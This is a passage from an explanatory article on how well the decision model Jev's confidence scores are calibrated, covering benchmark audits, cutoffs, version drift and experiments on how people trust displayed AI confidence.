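Jev gave the correct intent a probability of exactly zero in 6.2% of the messages, which is about 76 messages, or three in ten of its mistakes. A cutoff may still send some of these messages to a person, but no cutoff or temperature can recover the correct intent, and trying Jev's second choice won't find it. Rounding probably explains many of the zeros, because with 77 options, giving each at least 0.01 would leave at most 0.24 for the top answer.

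A larger university test supports Islam's result. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested Jev on 3,076 messages from the same dataset and found an accuracy of 79.7% and an ECE of 0.087. The confidence scores also separated correct answers from errors well, and the most confident half of Jev's answers were 96.3% accurate.

### Why the direction of the error changes

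Jev can be underconfident about crashes and overconfident about banking because calibration depends on the task as well as the model. Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on 37 datasets and found a different pattern for each way of asking:

- When Jev chose one answer from a list, its average confidence was too high on 20 of 22 datasets, though often only slightly.
- On single yes-or-no questions, its average probability of "yes" was 47%, and the true rate was 52%.
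- When a request asked about many labels at once, most of them rare, the average probability of "yes" was 21% and the true rate was 4%.

The last pattern resembles the crash audit. Jev answers each question separately, so it can't use the fact that only one or two of 28 emotions usually apply to a comment. Its input also doesn't include how common an event is. If a report's wording makes an event's odds nine times higher, the event's probability is 90% when it occurs in half of all reports but only 8% when it occurs in one report in 100, even though the text is the same.

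Label quality also affects calibration results. The 77 banking intents partly overlap, so a sensible answer may not match the official label, and the mismatch counts as overconfidence. Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem by generating support tickets and emails whose labels followed from stated rules. Jev was underconfident on every question in their main calibration test.

But Jev's confidence responded poorly to missing information. When Sharma and colleagues removed a line from the tickets so that two priority levels fitted equally well, Jev still gave its top level an average probability of 89%. Islam cites a simpler test from a GitHub post, in which Jev predicted 400 rolls of a fair die. It chose 1 every time, with an average probability of 83%, and was right 19% of the time.

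Tests on public datasets may also make Jev look better than it is. Deußer and colleagues found that it did better on the calculation-heavy subjects of MMLU, a well-known set of exam questions, than on the others. Two open models did worse on those subjects, as expected of models that answer without writing out their working. The researchers think the most plausible explanation is that Jev's training included MMLU questions. If so, its calibration on MMLU is weak evidence of its calibration on new questions.

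### When software acts on the scores

Sharma and colleagues measured the harm from miscalibration in a ticket test that gave 2 penalty points for each level a priority was set too low and 1 for each level too high. Always taking Jev's top answer resulted in 1,080 penalty points per 10,000 tickets. Choosing the priority with the lowest expected penalty, which would be the best rule if the probabilities were accurate, resulted in 2,300.

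The results were worse in their phishing test, where they assumed that missing an attack was as bad as 20 false alarms. The program therefore flagged any email that Jev gave more than a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of being phishing. Jev gave nearly all legitimate emails a higher probability than that, so the program flagged 498 of 500. Jev's confidence still separated its correct answers from its errors at least as well as any other tested model's did, so a cutoff chosen on labelled emails would probably have worked much better.

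High confidence scores can also overstate accuracy. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of Jev on 8,742 medical items. Answers with a probability of at least 0.90 were only about 80% accurate. Version 1.13 gave 1,819 answers a probability of 1, and 102 of them were wrong.

Du and colleagues then asked about each option separately, as a yes-or-no question, and rescaled the results to sum to one. At the same cutoff, accuracy rose to between 90% and 97%, but the share of questions answered fell from about 41% to between 19% and 25%. Much of the gain came from answering fewer questions. When both methods answered the same 25% of questions, the new method was at most about 2.5 percentage points more accurate.

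Even so, a cutoff on Jev's probability scores can catch more errors than one on a general model's stated confidence. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) compared Jev with GPT-6 Sol on a set of medical exam questions. Jev made more mistakes, 346 against 237, but a cutoff of 0.9 would have let through only 48 of them, compared with 180 of GPT-6 Sol's.

A cutoff also has to suit the users' locale. Brom and Li set one on English messages so that released answers would be 95% accurate, then tried it in 51 other locales. The released answers met that target in eight. They also tested choosing the cutoff that just reaches the target on the labelled sample, with no margin for chance. This missed the target in 147 of 190 tests covering Jev and an open alternative, Laya. A method with a statistical safety margin met the target in all 190, but in only four of six further tests on newly collected messages.

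### Why audits of closed models expire

Tang and Zheng report that every September paper on Jev that names a version used 1.13. By October, Du and colleagues were also testing version 1.14. The two versions differed by less than a point in overall accuracy, but with the separate yes-or-no questions and a cutoff of 0.90, released answers were 90% accurate with one version and 97% with the other. Anyone relying on that cutoff could not have detected this difference from average accuracy alone.

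Rafe and Das call audits of commercial systems "perishable" because TypeSafe can change or withdraw a model, and then nobody can repeat the test. Open models don't have this problem, and some are at least as well calibrated. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.053 for Jev on 36 datasets and 0.015 for SII-Decision-27B, a model of similar accuracy that the paper itself introduces.

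A customer can still detect many changes. Rafe and Das recorded the version name returned with every answer. Sharma and colleagues ran the same 200 items at the start of each session and compared the answers with those from the previous run. A few differences are normal, because Jev doesn't always give the same answer twice. In one study that Tang and Zheng reviewed, 4 of 510 labels changed when the researchers repeated an identical request.

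Repeating an audit is cheap once the labels exist. Islam's 1,232 requests cost $0.094, and the labels remain valid after an update as long as the customers' messages stay similar. A company that uses Jev could rerun its labelled cases every week for a few dollars a year.

### What people infer from an answer

Many products show their answers to a person, who decides whether to rely on them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked participants to read a model's answers and explanations for multiple-choice or short-answer questions and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with confidence scores taken from the model's probabilities.

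Participants overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the default explanations. They were also worse than the models' internal scores at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made participants more confident, even though they did not make the answers more accurate.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording of the explanations to express different levels of certainty. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that the model's text leaves out useful information contained in its probabilities. The improvement depends on a reasonable internal score, which several of the models in earlier sections did not have.

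In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether wording that expresses uncertainty changes what people do. In a preregistered experiment, 404 participants answered medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine used phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

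In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou and colleagues found that language models seldom expressed uncertainty, even when they were wrong. When the models were prompted to express their confidence, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. Participants in the paper's experiments relied heavily on the models' answers whether or not the wording expressed certainty.

### Does showing a score improve decisions?

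Showing people a model's confidence score can change when they trust the model without making their decisions more accurate, as Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. In their first experiment, 72 participants used census profiles and a model's advice to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants who saw the model's confidence appropriately followed its advice more when the score was high and less when it was low, but their final decisions were no more accurate than those of participants who didn't see it.

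For example, suppose a model is 95% accurate on 60 high-confidence cases and 60% accurate on 40 low-confidence ones, so it gets 81 of 100 right. If a reviewer takes over the 40 low-confidence cases and is also right 60% of the time, the total is still 81. A specialist who is right on 80% of them raises it to 89. The score picks out the cases where the model is less accurate equally well both times, but it improves the total only if the reviewer is more accurate on those cases than the model. The same condition limited the cascades in which both models did poorly on the same questions.

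Uncalibrated scores may help people more than calibrated ones. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this on four tasks with hundreds of participants. Inflating the confidence shown with the AI's advice improved people's final judgments, probably because they otherwise gave good advice too little weight. Designing a product this way is risky because the benefit depends on how much each reader discounts the score, and a reader who takes an inflated number at face value will be misled.

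Confident mistakes also have lasting effects. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala and colleagues had participants bet on whether a system's answers were right. A few answers with misleading confidence scores reduced both trust and winnings, which were slow to recover. Correcting a product's bad scores a week after launch may therefore help little.

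*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy* (2024) reports two experiments. In the first, miscalibrated confidence scores led to worse decisions, and participants had difficulty noticing the miscalibration. In the second, the researchers told participants how well calibrated the scores were. Participants then recognised the bad scores but relied too little on the system's advice, even when it was right, so their decisions did not improve. Developers are better placed to correct the scores because they can collect labelled cases, while a user usually sees one answer at a time.
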